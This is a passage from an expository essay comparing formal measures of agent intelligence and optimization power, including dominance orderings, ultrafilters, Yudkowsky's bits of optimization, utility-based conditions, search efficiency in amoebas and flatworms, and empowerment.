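| Start right, switch after a pull that doesn't pay | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting left | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the first two environments, the policy that starts left and switches dominates both the one that always pulls left and the one that alternates. It loses at most one pull while learning which arm is better. Neither switching policy dominates the other, because each scores one point more in the environment where its first guess is right. If we compare long-run average reward instead of total reward, both average 1 in either environment, and both dominate the policy that always pulls left.

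With the trap added, always pulling left has the best score in one environment, so it is no longer dominated. The alternating policy is still dominated because it does no better in the trap than the policies that switch.

The comparison of long-run averages extends to all ergodic decision processes. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies* shows that this class has self-optimizing policies, whose average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in the class. Judged by long-run average reward, such a policy dominates any policy whose average stays below the best possible in some environment. Leike and Hutter add that in this class even a dogmatic prior cannot permanently impair AIXI's performance, provided that AIXI looks further and further ahead over time. The choice of weights then affects how long the agent takes to learn but not how well it eventually does.

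Leike reaches a similar conclusion about regret, the gap between an agent's total reward and that of the best policy in hindsight. No agent can guarantee that its regret per cycle shrinks to zero when there are traps. Some agents can guarantee this if they can recover from their mistakes and their discounting of the future meets mild conditions. One example is Thompson sampling, which repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

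Another approach is to keep the traps and compare each agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. Some agents approach this standard in every computable environment, at least on average over time. But as Leike and Hutter observe, an agent can also meet it by falling into a trap, because no policy could do better from there. Restricting the class to ergodic processes avoids counting such an agent as optimal, but it excludes death, bankruptcy and other irreversible losses, so the resulting ranking is of little use for comparing agents that face such risks.

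### Environments as voters

One agent dominates another only if it does at least as well in every environment. One could instead treat each environment as a voter that prefers whichever agent earns more reward in it, and look for a voting rule that doesn't require unanimity.

Majority rule doesn't always give a ranking. Suppose agents D, E and F rank DEF, from best to worst, in one environment, EFD in a second and FDE in a third. D beats E in two of the three environments, E beats F in two, and F beats D in two. Whichever agent we put first, another agent beats it in a majority of environments.

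The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority rule. Suppose that finitely many voters rank at least three candidates, and that a rule turns any combination of their rankings into a single group ranking, which may contain ties. Suppose also that the group prefers one candidate to another whenever every voter does, and that its ranking of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two. Then the rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that the group always shares the preferences of one particular voter. The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted average of scores, because the average also uses the sizes of the scores, which Arrow's voters don't report.

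A dictatorship among environments would mean judging agents by a single test. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, shows why that would be a poor measure. For any agent and any deterministic environment, there is a second agent that earns exactly the same reward by repeating the first agent's sequence of actions from memory, ignoring everything it observes.

Arrow's theorem applies only to finitely many voters, and Alexander uses infinitely many environments to get around it. His method relies on an ultrafilter, which is a collection of sets of environments that count as winning blocs. It follows four rules:

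- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- Any set that contains a winning bloc is also one.
- The overlap of two winning blocs is a winning bloc.
- For every set, either the set or its complement (all the other environments) is a winning bloc.

Agent A ranks above agent B if the environments in which A earns more form a winning bloc. The agents tie if the environments in which they earn the same form a winning bloc. For any two agents, exactly one of "A is better", "B is better" and "they are equal" is true. The ranking is also transitive. If A earns more than B throughout one winning bloc and B earns more than C throughout another, A earns more than C wherever the blocs overlap. That overlap is also a winning bloc, so A ranks above C. This gives a total order of all deterministic agents, with ties allowed, without using numerical weights.

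To avoid a dictatorship, the ultrafilter must be free, meaning that no single environment is a winning bloc. Free ultrafilters exist, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can exhibit one, so nobody can use the method to compare two actual agents. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead uses the method to prove that certain changes of format preserve the order of agents, after its authors failed to prove such results for Legg and Hutter's measure.

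The choice of ultrafilter is at least as arbitrary as a choice of weights. Number the environments, and suppose that A earns more than B in all the even ones and less in all the odd ones. Either the even environments or the odd ones must be a winning bloc, but the four rules don't determine which. In a free ultrafilter, no finite set can be a winning bloc, so A could beat B in the first billion environments and still rank below it. No finite number of tests could therefore establish which agent ranks higher.

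The method can even tie an agent with one it dominates. Suppose the first observation reveals whether an environment is even or odd, and agent M copies A in the even ones and B in the odd ones. M does as well as A in every even environment and better in every odd one, so M dominates A. But if the even environments form a winning bloc, M and A tie because they earn the same reward in all of them. Alexander proves more generally that a team always ties with one of its two members if it commits to one member's policy when the two would first act differently. This is a strange property for a measure of general ability, since M has the strengths of both A and B.

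The method also ignores margins, so a lead of 10,000 in an environment counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander argues that every environment has otherwise identical copies with all rewards multiplied by some number, so the size of a lead has no fixed meaning. He accepts that different ultrafilters may rank agents differently, and suggests that they measure different types of intelligence. This resembles the argument that choosing a reference machine means choosing a kind of intelligence, except that nobody can specify the choice of ultrafilter.

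### Abilities measured on different scales

So far, agents have had a numerical score in each environment, but some abilities may not allow that. Judges can often say which of two essays is better but not by how much, while memory span has a true zero and a unit. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, ask whether dimensions with such different scales can be combined. Their examples include democracy, biodiversity and welfare.

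The argument starts from an impossibility theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which resembles Arrow's. The theorem assumes that every possible combination of scores yields an overall ranking based only on those scores. An agent that is better on every dimension must rank higher overall, and arbitrarily small changes in the scores must not overturn a strict ranking. Relabeling a scale in a way that preserves its information must not change the ranking either. Under these conditions, if there are at least two groups of dimensions and scores cannot be compared across groups, one group alone must determine the overall ranking.

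Suppose we rank agents by two abilities: essay writing, measured on an ordinal scale, and negotiation, measured on an interval scale. X writes better than Y but negotiates worse. Take any other pair with the same pattern. We can relabel their essay scores to match those of X and Y, because an ordinal scale allows any change that preserves order. We can also relabel their negotiation scores to match, because an interval scale lets us choose the zero and the unit. If relabeling can't affect the ranking, every such pair must be ranked the same way as X and Y. The same ability therefore decides every conflict, even when its lead is tiny and the other ability's lead is enormous.

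Hedden and Nebel reject the condition on relabeling because it treats real differences like changes of units. If one observer's figures for the length, width and height of some objects are twice another's, the first may have measured in half inches instead of inches, or may believe that the objects are twice as large. Likewise, two agents who differ slightly in writing and greatly in negotiation are really unlike two for whom the reverse is true, even if we could describe both pairs with the same numbers.

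This answer seems right, and it means that abilities on different scales do not rule out an overall ranking. But Hedden and Nebel allow many rules for producing one and defend none of them. Their example rule assigns numbers to the ordinal dimension, picks a unit for each of the others and adds up the results, so choosing the numbers and units has the same effect as choosing weights.

Intelligence appears to fit Hedden and Nebel's case if it consists of abilities as different as writing, memory and negotiation. But they assume that we already agree on the dimensions, and there is no agreed list for intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids the problem of scales by stipulating that every environment gives rewards in the same units, with a total of at most 1. That stipulation is itself a choice about how much success in one environment counts relative to success in another.

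Optimization power is easier to define for a single goal. If the goal is to make money, writing and negotiation matter only through the money they bring in, so the goal determines how much skill at one makes up for a lack of the other. Nobody has to choose that exchange rate, although it may be hard to discover.

### Clear verdicts for some pairs

Dropping the requirement that every pair be comparable also avoids the impossibility theorem. The remaining conditions then allow the dominance rule, which ranks one thing at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on every dimension. Hedden and Nebel prefer to keep complete rankings because they think comparisons such as "more democratic than" apply to every pair. They allow that it may be indeterminate which rule a concept follows. If so, "A is more intelligent than B" could be true under some acceptable rules and false under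 others, and a defender of partial orders could reasonably decline to say whether it is true.

The defender can still rank A and B above C. Partial agreement about weights settles more comparisons. Suppose people keep environment 3 at 1/4 and disagree about the exact weight of environment 2, but all put it between 10% and 30% of the total. They can agree that A is better than B, because that whole range lies below the point where B overtakes A. They need to agree only on a range of weights, although someone has to defend its limits.

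Leaving two agents unranked is different from calling them equal. If A and B were equal, a slight improvement in A would put it ahead. But raising A's score in environment 1 from 0.9 to 0.91 does not make A dominate B, because A still does worse than B in environment 2.

The drawback is that a single weakness can leave two agents unranked. A machine that outperforms every human on 99 tasks out of 100, but does worse than some human on the last, does not dominate that human. This holds whether the last task is running a company or folding a shirt. Calling the machine superior overall requires dropping the last task from the class or limiting how much it can count.

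## Bits of optimization

Dominance needs only ranks, but it leaves many pairs of agents unranked. Yudkowsky's measure also starts from ranks, but it produces a number because it covers one goal at a time and also uses a probability for each outcome. He sketched it in September 2008 in the blog post *Optimization* (not Dovetail's page of the same title) and filled in the details a month later in *Measuring optimization power*.

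### From ranks to bits

The calculation has four steps.

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best by the agent's goal. Outcomes may tie.
2. Decide how much each outcome counts. If there are finitely many, one can simply count them equally. More generally, each outcome gets its probability under the baseline distribution, which describes what would have happened without the agent.
3. Add up the probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent reached.
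4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total.

Suppose a lock has ten switches, each either up or down, and only one of the 1,024 settings opens it. If someone opens the lock, the share of settings at least as good as the one chosen is 1/1,024, so the score is −log₂(1/1,024), or 10 bits. If the lock stays shut, every setting is at least as good as the one chosen, so the score is −log₂(1), or 0 bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so 20 bits means a share of about one in a million.

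*Draft introduction to optimization* gives an example with three fair coins, where the goal is to get as many heads as possible. The eight possible sequences fall into four ranks.

| Heads | Sequences | Chance of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bits put the outcomes in the same order as the original ranking. The baseline only determines how far apart they are.

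### What the number depends on

Three heads from three fair coins scores 3 bits for someone who wants heads and 0 bits for someone who wants tails. If the coins land heads 90% of the time, three heads has a baseline probability of 0.729 and scores only 0.46 bits for the person who wants heads. The score depends on the outcome, the goal and the baseline, so it can be used to compare two agents only if they share the same goal and baseline.

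The goal and the baseline also limit how many bits an agent can score. One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI can score about 1 bit at most, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a power plant around a star to keep checking that the coin is gone. A child who puts the coin in a pocket scores the same. Two agents can therefore have equal scores but differ enormously in what they could do with a harder goal.

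A high score doesn't always reflect a difficult action, either. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter compared two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first gives vastly more bits. As with the village idiot's password, the score depends partly on the agent's situation.

The number of bits also includes luck. Someone who sets the ten switches at random will open the lock once in 1,024 attempts on average, and will score 10 bits when that happens. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* corrects for this by averaging the bits over everything an action could lead to. Someone who knows the combination then scores 10 bits, while someone setting the switches at random scores 10/1,024, or about 0.01.

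Someone could still inflate the score by choosing the goal afterward. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so if we declare that a mind wanted the sequence that came up, we credit that mind with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal only if doing so makes events easier to describe or predict. Stating a random sequence as the goal takes as many bits as reporting it as the result, so the goal doesn't shorten the description.

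Yudkowsky also treats a highly optimized outcome as strong evidence that an optimizer produced it. One reader pointed out that the number of bits isn't enough to show this, because we also need to know what an optimizer would probably have achieved. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though a random outcome would be that good only once in 1,024 tries.

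### Solved games and exhaustive search

A reader objected that the number of bits doesn't track how hard a task is, and compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighboring digits may differ. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code are enough. In the second, the digits have to form a music file that sounds nice. This is much harder, but success scores fewer bits because far more outputs qualify. Others made a similar point about landscapes. A program that climbs the only hill on a map scores the same number of bits as one that finds the highest of many peaks, if the two summits are equally rare.

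Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it. It would be the harder task for a searcher that tries random outputs and learns only whether each one passes. He concluded that human judgments of impressiveness need a more complicated definition, with bits of optimization as one ingredient. One complication is deciding what to count. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once and got a program that wins many games, while the program has to search for moves again in every game.

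With this reply, the numbers make sense, but the bits measure how rarely the baseline would produce the result rather than how difficult it is for any particular agent to achieve.

A program exists that plays provably correct checkers from the usual starting position. Yudkowsky considers it the most powerful optimizer possible for this game, though perhaps not the most efficient, and thinks it irrelevant that the program is deterministic. He rejects the argument that checkers now requires no optimization, like water running downhill. A proof that the program plays correctly doesn't change how often random play would do as well.

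A more serious problem is that bits of optimization, like universal intelligence, don't account for time or computation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's first post noted that the best algorithm by such a measure is usually an exhaustive search. Someone who tries every setting of the ten switches will eventually open the lock and get the full 10 bits. One possible reply is that the environment can include a deadline, and a search that misses it achieves nothing. This works for scoring a whole system, including its hardware and time limit, but not for scoring an algorithm on its own.

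Yudkowsky keeps the measure of optimization power unchanged and defines intelligence as *efficient* optimization, the bits divided by the resources used. He calls evolution stupid by this standard because it takes millions of species and vast amounts of time to do what engineers do with much less.

Dividing bits by resources, however, can make the same method look less intelligent the longer it runs. A searcher who tries 1,000 random designs and keeps the best will typically get around 10 bits, or about 0.01 bits per try. One who tries a million will get around 20 bits, or about 0.00002 bits per try, and so will look 500 times less intelligent. Some readers therefore preferred a production function, an economist's term for the curve showing how much output each amount of resources yields. Two such curves can cross, in which case one agent is better with few resources and the other with many.

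A commenter on *Economic definition of intelligence* argued that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals. An agent whose ultimate goal covers everything it cares about has nothing else to save resources for, so its efficiency at reaching that goal doesn't matter.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, applies the idea of efficiency to AI systems by comparing the number of actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment with a human baseline. The benchmark's designers list data, time, computing and risk as resources, and call it an "opinionated decision" to reduce them all to the number of actions. That number reflects how much of an environment a system had to explore, but a system that computes for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly, so the benchmark answers only part of the objection.

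### A baseline without the agent

The baseline is supposed to describe a world without the agent's optimization. Demski (2023) argues in *Meaning and Agency* that describing such a world is harder than it sounds. For example, when a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know, you can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

You can measure the friend's optimization power against a driver who turns left or right at random. If there are ten intersections and only one route leads to the airport, arriving is worth 10 bits. But you know the friend is trying to get there, so you might be 95% sure they will arrive. Relative to that belief, arriving is worth only 0.07 bits.

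To get the larger number, you have to forget that the friend is pursuing a goal while keeping the rest of your beliefs, including those about roads and cars. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would need an "agency detector" to identify what to forget. If so, you could use the measure to confirm that something is an agent, but not to find one.

One commenter replied that people do this kind of forgetting all the time, as when they judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done in the same situation. Demski agreed but doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical version. The comparison also suggests a way to avoid the problem. Replacing the agent with an explicit substitute, such as a random driver or an average one, gives a definite baseline without any forgetting. Someone still has to identify the agent and choose the substitute, so this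 method is enough to compare two known agents at the same task but not to discover agents in an unfamiliar system.

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a critic objected that a measure based on surprise should shrink as we learn more about how an agent works, so someone who understood everything would see no optimization anywhere. The reply was that the measure uses how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, and learning about the optimizer doesn't change that. Another participant pointed out that the difficulty then lies in specifying the baseline, meaning what would happen without the optimizer. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this already contains most of what we wanted to know about how hard the task is.

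Demski's alternative doesn't use a baseline. Alice endorses Bob's belief if, on learning that Bob gives an event probability p, she would give it probability p too. For example, if Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice hasn't, she will endorse his belief about it because she knows it is more accurate than hers. Demski extends this to choices, and suggests that we perceive agency when something does a job better than we could.

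An evaluator who sees two advisers' choices could rank one adviser above the other if the evaluator would always follow that one. Demski expected this relation, called endorsement, to be transitive, as a ranking must be, but a reader found a counterexample. Suppose you want to guess how a hidden coin landed. Yvonne and Zoe both see it, but Yvonne reports it wrongly a quarter of the time and Zoe one time in a hundred. Xavier reports only whether Zoe has made a mistake.

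- Between Zoe and Yvonne, you always follow Zoe.
- Between Yvonne and Xavier, you always follow Yvonne, because Xavier's report is useless if you don't know what Zoe said.
- Between Zoe and Xavier, you don't always follow Zoe. When Xavier reports a mistake, you do the opposite of what Zoe recommends.

Zoe ranks above Yvonne and Yvonne above Xavier, but Zoe doesn't rank above Xavier. Endorsement as defined is therefore not transitive, so it doesn't even give a partial order. Demski accepted the example and wondered whether some other definition would be transitive.

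### Six conditions for a better measure

Bits of optimization depend only on the ranks of outcomes, but an agent facing uncertainty needs utilities. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that uses both utilities and probabilities.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* first replaces the share of probability with a share of expected utility, counting utility from the worst outcome upward. Suppose there are three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, each with a baseline chance of 1/3. The best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the expected utility, so reaching it is worth 0.81 bits. If we add an outcome with utility −1,000 that can never happen, reaching the best outcome is worth 1.58 bits. The paper describes the effect as making the score arbitrarily low, but by its own definition the score approaches the ordinary number of bits as the impossible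 outcome gets worse. Either way, an outcome that cannot happen shouldn't affect the score.

The researcher John Wentworth proposed turning a utility function into a probability distribution, so that raising expected utility is the same as shortening the expected description of the outcome in bits. But these bits are just units of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits without changing any of the agent's choices.

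Later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed six formal conditions for a measure of optimization. Its inputs are a utility function, the baseline distribution over outcomes, and the distribution that the agent brings about.

1. **Continuity.** Small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the measure.
2. **Scaling.** Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
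3. **Translation.** Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing.
4. **Zero.** If the agent leaves expected utility at its baseline level, the measure is 0.
5. **Strict monotonicity.** If one distribution has higher expected utility than another, it gets a higher score.
6. **Convex-linearity.** If an agent chooses between two distributions by tossing a coin, its score is the average of their scores, and the same holds for any other odds.

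They added an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it shouldn't merely restate expected utility. Their Proposition 1 shows that any measure that meets the first six conditions does exactly that. It must have the form

a × (expected utility with the agent − expected utility under the baseline),

where a is a positive number that can depend on the goal and the baseline but not on what the agent does. (This leaves aside agents that are indifferent between all outcomes.)

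The proof starts from condition 6, which makes a distribution's score the average of the scores of its outcomes. Condition 5 then requires those scores to rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, two sets of numbers can rank all gambles the same way only if they differ at most in their zero and unit. Condition 4 sets the zero at the baseline, so only the unit is left to choose.

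Yudkowsky's measure meets conditions 2, 3 and 6 and fails the others. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that it fails condition 5 with an example that has utilities 0, 3 and 4 and a uniform baseline. The worst outcome scores 0 bits, the middle outcome log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits and the best log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The table compares the expected bits with a measure that meets all six conditions and whose unit is the gap between the best and worst utilities.

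| What the agent brings about | Expected utility | Expected bits | Rescaled gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| The same chances as the baseline | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| A coin flip between worst and best | 2 | 0.79 | −0.08 |

The order by bits is the reverse of the order by expected utility. An agent that changes nothing gets more bits than one that guarantees a good result, and an agent that makes things worse on average gets the most. This happens because a chance at a rare outcome earns more bits than a more common outcome that is nearly as good. The measure also isn't continuous in utility. If the middle utility rises from 3 to 3.999, the best outcome still gets 1.58 bits, but at 4 the two outcomes tie and the best outcome gets only 0.58.

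One reader questioned conditions 4 and 5 by imagining someone who wants as much income as possible and could earn more in a menial job than by robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it. The reader doubted that the robbery must take less optimization power just because it pays less. A possible defense of the conditions is that we want to credit an agent only for what is useful to it. The disagreement seems to be over whether optimization power should measure how difficult a result is to achieve or how valuable it is to the agent. Expected utility already measures value, so conditions based on value unsurprisingly lead back to it.

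For a single goal and a fixed baseline, a measure that meets the six conditions ranks all agents, and the choice of *a* doesn't affect the ranking. When comparing agents across goals, *a* sets how much a score on one goal counts relative to a score on another. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel leave open the possibility that some clever choice of *a* would be informative, but their conditions don't determine what it would be.

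### Giving up the average

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping condition 6. His measure starts with how much an agent disturbs the world, whatever its goal, and then counts only the part of the disturbance that the result required.

One way to quantify a disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline p to another distribution q, which is the sum over all outcomes of p × log₂(p/q). It is 0 if the distributions are the same, and it grows as outcomes that are likely under p become less likely under q. Garrabrant's measure is the smallest divergence from the baseline to any distribution with at least as much expected utility as the agent achieved. Any disturbance beyond that minimum was not needed to achieve that expected utility.

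In the three-outcome example, guaranteeing the middle outcome gives an expected utility of 3. The distribution nearest to the baseline that does as well gives the worst, middle and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The agent's score is that distribution's divergence, which is 1/3 × log₂ 2 + 1/3 × log₂ 1 + 1/3 × log₂(2/3), or about 0.14 bits.

If expected utility falls below the baseline, the measure is negative. Its size is the smallest divergence needed to get from the agent's distribution to one as good as the baseline. The coin flip between worst and best gets −0.02 bits. The measure meets the first five conditions, so it again ranks the agents by expected utility.

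Without condition 6, single outcomes don't have scores that we can average. If a good and a bad result are equally likely under the baseline, a method that raises the chance of the good result to 99% scores 2.33 bits. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to use this method or do nothing has a 74.5% chance of the good result. The average of the scores for using the method and doing nothing is 1.16 bits, but the agent scores only 0.20.

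The score also becomes infinite when the best outcome is certain. A person who always opens the ten-switch lock gets an infinite score instead of 10 bits, while one who opens it 99% of the time gets 6.63. This makes the measure very sensitive to tiny differences in reliability, which would be hard to estimate for a real agent.

For a fixed goal and baseline, Garrabrant's measure ranks agents the same way expected utility does, so its advantage must come from comparing results across goals, which it puts in a common unit. By this measure, opening the lock 99% of the time counts as more optimization than getting the good one of two equally likely results 99% of the time. But the comparison still depends on both baselines and on the choice of divergence, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel mention that other notions of disturbance would also work.

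### Rankings without utilities

Alex Altair, who wrote *Draft introduction to optimization*, rejects the idea that a measure of optimization should involve utilities. In 2012 Altair tried to define optimization through the rate of change of expected utility, but the result depended on where zero was set on the utility scale. In Altair's later view, a system only has to move up an ordering to count as optimizing. Probes that roll into craters do this without preferring anything.

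Altair calls the number of bits "absolute optimization" and treats it as a property of a state. The ordering must be total, because otherwise we couldn't tell whether to credit a system for getting past a given state. The ordering also ranks states regardless of what they lead to. If the goal is to have samples on Earth, a rocket about to launch with the samples ranks no higher than one that has exploded.

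In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair reserves utilities for agents, which have to choose between gambles. Suppose there are five states, A to E, from worst to best. One action leads to B with a 30% chance and to D with a 70% chance. Another leads to A with a 40% chance and to E with a 60% chance. The ordering doesn't determine which action is better. If the steps between states are equal, with utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected utility of 2.4, and a small change in the steps can make either one better. Altair argues that natural selection never has to make such a choice, because it produces random mutations and some of the organisms die.

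If Altair is right, the clash between bits and expected utility is not a flaw, because expected bits were never meant to guide choices between gambles. But *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* argues that we need to compare gambles to say which of two agents is the better optimizer, because most real environments involve chance.

One could give each state a value equal to its bits and compare the average for each action. If all five states are equally likely under the baseline, the first action averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39, so the second ranks higher. This breaks the tie only because the step from D to E is worth more than any other. The original measure did not use utilities, but the bits now serve as utilities derived from the baseline. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* notes that finding the best optimizer now amounts to maximizing reward.

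Even without chance, it is hard to compare agents over time. One agent may reach a very good state early and lose it, while another improves slowly. We can't average over time using ranks alone. We could compare the agents at a chosen moment, or compare their best or worst moments, but each rule favors a different kind of agent. Requiring every step to be at least as good as the last would exclude an agent that accepts a temporary loss for a later gain. Altair replied that a later state makes the earlier ones irrelevant, and that if an agent cares about remembering the past, its memory is part of the final state. That removes the need to average, but someone still has to choose when to measure the state.

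### Search efficiency in living things

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, measure the cost of reaching a goal instead of the rarity of the outcome. They define the search efficiency K as

K = log₁₀(expected cost of a blind search / expected cost for the agent).

The blind searcher moves at random but has the same available moves, restrictions and resource requirements as the agent. A K of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and each additional unit means it reaches the goal with a tenth of the resources. One unit equals about 3.32 bits.

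A searcher who picks settings of the ten-switch lock at random, without keeping track, needs 1,024 tries on average. Someone who opens it on the first try needs 1,024 times fewer, so K is 10 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's measure. Someone who needs eight tries gets 7 bits. An exhaustive search that never repeats a setting takes about 512 tries on average and gets only 1 bit. K thus handles the objection about exhaustive search without the odd results of dividing bits by resources.

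Chis-Ciure and Levin first apply K to an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, that follows a chemical trail to food 100 micrometers away, about ten times its own length. They estimate from measurements of how the cells wander that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, while the amoeba takes about 100. This makes the amoeba 150 to 200 times as efficient, with a K of about 2.2, or 7.2 to 7.6 bits. A different standard formula for the random walk would halve the estimated time but lower K by only 0.3, so the result is fairly robust.

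Their other case is a planarian, a type of flatworm. Barium chloride destroys the worm's head, but within 37 days in the same solution many worms grow a new one that tolerates the chemical. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity between the new heads and normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right combination of ten of these genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. Compared with 37 days, this gives a K of about 21, or 70 bits.

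The worm's 70 bits mostly reflect an assumption about the size of the search, which is that the worm must find the right combination of ten genes. If five genes were enough, there would be about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ combinations, and K would be about 8.6. If a million combinations of ten worked equally well, K would fall by about 6. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative because the worm may have to coordinate many more than ten genes, and they acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search. Biologists have measured how amoebas wander, but nobody has observed a worm searching blindly through combinations of genes.

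Chis-Ciure and Levin want K to place amoebas, flatworms and brains on the same scale. K can meaningfully rank two amoebas on the same trail, because it measures both against the same blind search. But the flatworm's score of 21 and the amoeba's 2.2 don't show that the flatworm is better at finding things, because the amoeba could not have scored close to 21 on its task even if it had gone straight to the food at top speed.

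## Empowerment and other measures that fix no single goal

The amoeba's score and the flatworm's are hard to compare because each refers to a single task. One response is to leave goals out and measure how much an agent can affect. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced such a measure, called empowerment, in 2005. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. Another response is to measure agents against many goals instead of one.

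### Counting what an agent can reach

Empowerment is the maximum information that an agent's next n actions can carry to its later observations:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of n actions, S is the observation that follows it, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, including random ones. I(A; S) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. In this case the actions are the message, the world is the channel, and the agent's sensors are the receiver.

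When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent on a grid can stay put or move north, east, south or west. It senses only its own position, and moving into a wall does nothing.

| Position | Cells reachable in one step | Bits | Cells reachable in two steps | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
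| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |

On open floor, the 25 possible sequences of two moves lead to only 13 cells because many sequences end in the same place. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and his coauthors found five-step empowerment values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable cells.

Empowerment is lower when actions have unreliable results. A lever with two settings gives an agent 1 bit of empowerment if each setting always produces its own result. If each setting produces the other's result 10% of the time, the lever gives 0.53 bits, and if it does so half the time, the lever gives none. An agent that cannot influence anything it perceives has an empowerment of 0, so the scale has a true zero.

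Empowerment depends on what the agent can sense as well as on what it can do. In another of Klyubin's grids, the agent can push a box. If it senses only its own position, every starting point has the same empowerment. If it also senses the box, empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. The agent's actions have the same effects on the world whether or not it senses the box. If the box is too heavy to push, sensing it does not change empowerment.

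Someone setting the ten-switch lock has 10 bits of empowerment if they observe the switches and 1 bit if they observe only whether the lock opens. Knowing the combination raised the expected bits of optimization from about 0.01 to 10, but it doesn't change either empowerment figure, because empowerment is a maximum over every way of setting the switches. Empowerment therefore measures an agent's situation, including its body and sensors, much more than its skill. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between agent and environment.

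An agent's empowerment can also depend on other agents. Salge and colleagues describe scenarios in which one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense, and others in which selfish agents all end up highly empowered. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

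### How the horizon changes the order

Someone has to choose n, the number of steps to look ahead. On the grid, open floor has higher empowerment than the corner whether n is one or two, but in other cases the order depends on n.

Suppose agent G must immediately choose one of eight rooms and can never leave it. G has 3 bits of empowerment at every horizon. Agent H chooses between two new paths at each step, and no two paths ever meet. After n steps H could be in any of 2ⁿ places, so its empowerment at horizon n is n bits.

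| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent G | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent H | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

G is ahead for the first two steps, they tie at step three, and H is ahead from then on. Which has more control therefore depends on when the control is needed. If both face a flood in two steps, G is in the better position, with its eight rooms.

Choosing a very long horizon can leave empowerment unable to rank states. On a 10-by-10 grid without enclosed areas, an agent with 100 steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell has the same empowerment of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents that can do everything see no difference between positions. Empowerment may also never settle on a value as the horizon grows. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example of a state whose empowerment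 alternates forever between odd and even horizons.

The same paper points out that the original measure ignores the states an agent passes through before the final one. Two positions can lead to the same number of final states even though only one lets the agent choose its route. Later versions count whole trajectories instead and let the agent react to what it sees while acting, but they still need a time window.

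If the actions, sensors and horizon are fixed, empowerment gives a total order of situations by how much influence an agent could have in them, whether or not it would want any of the results.

### Averaging over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses goals to decide which options are worth having. The full definition of its measure, POWER, is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

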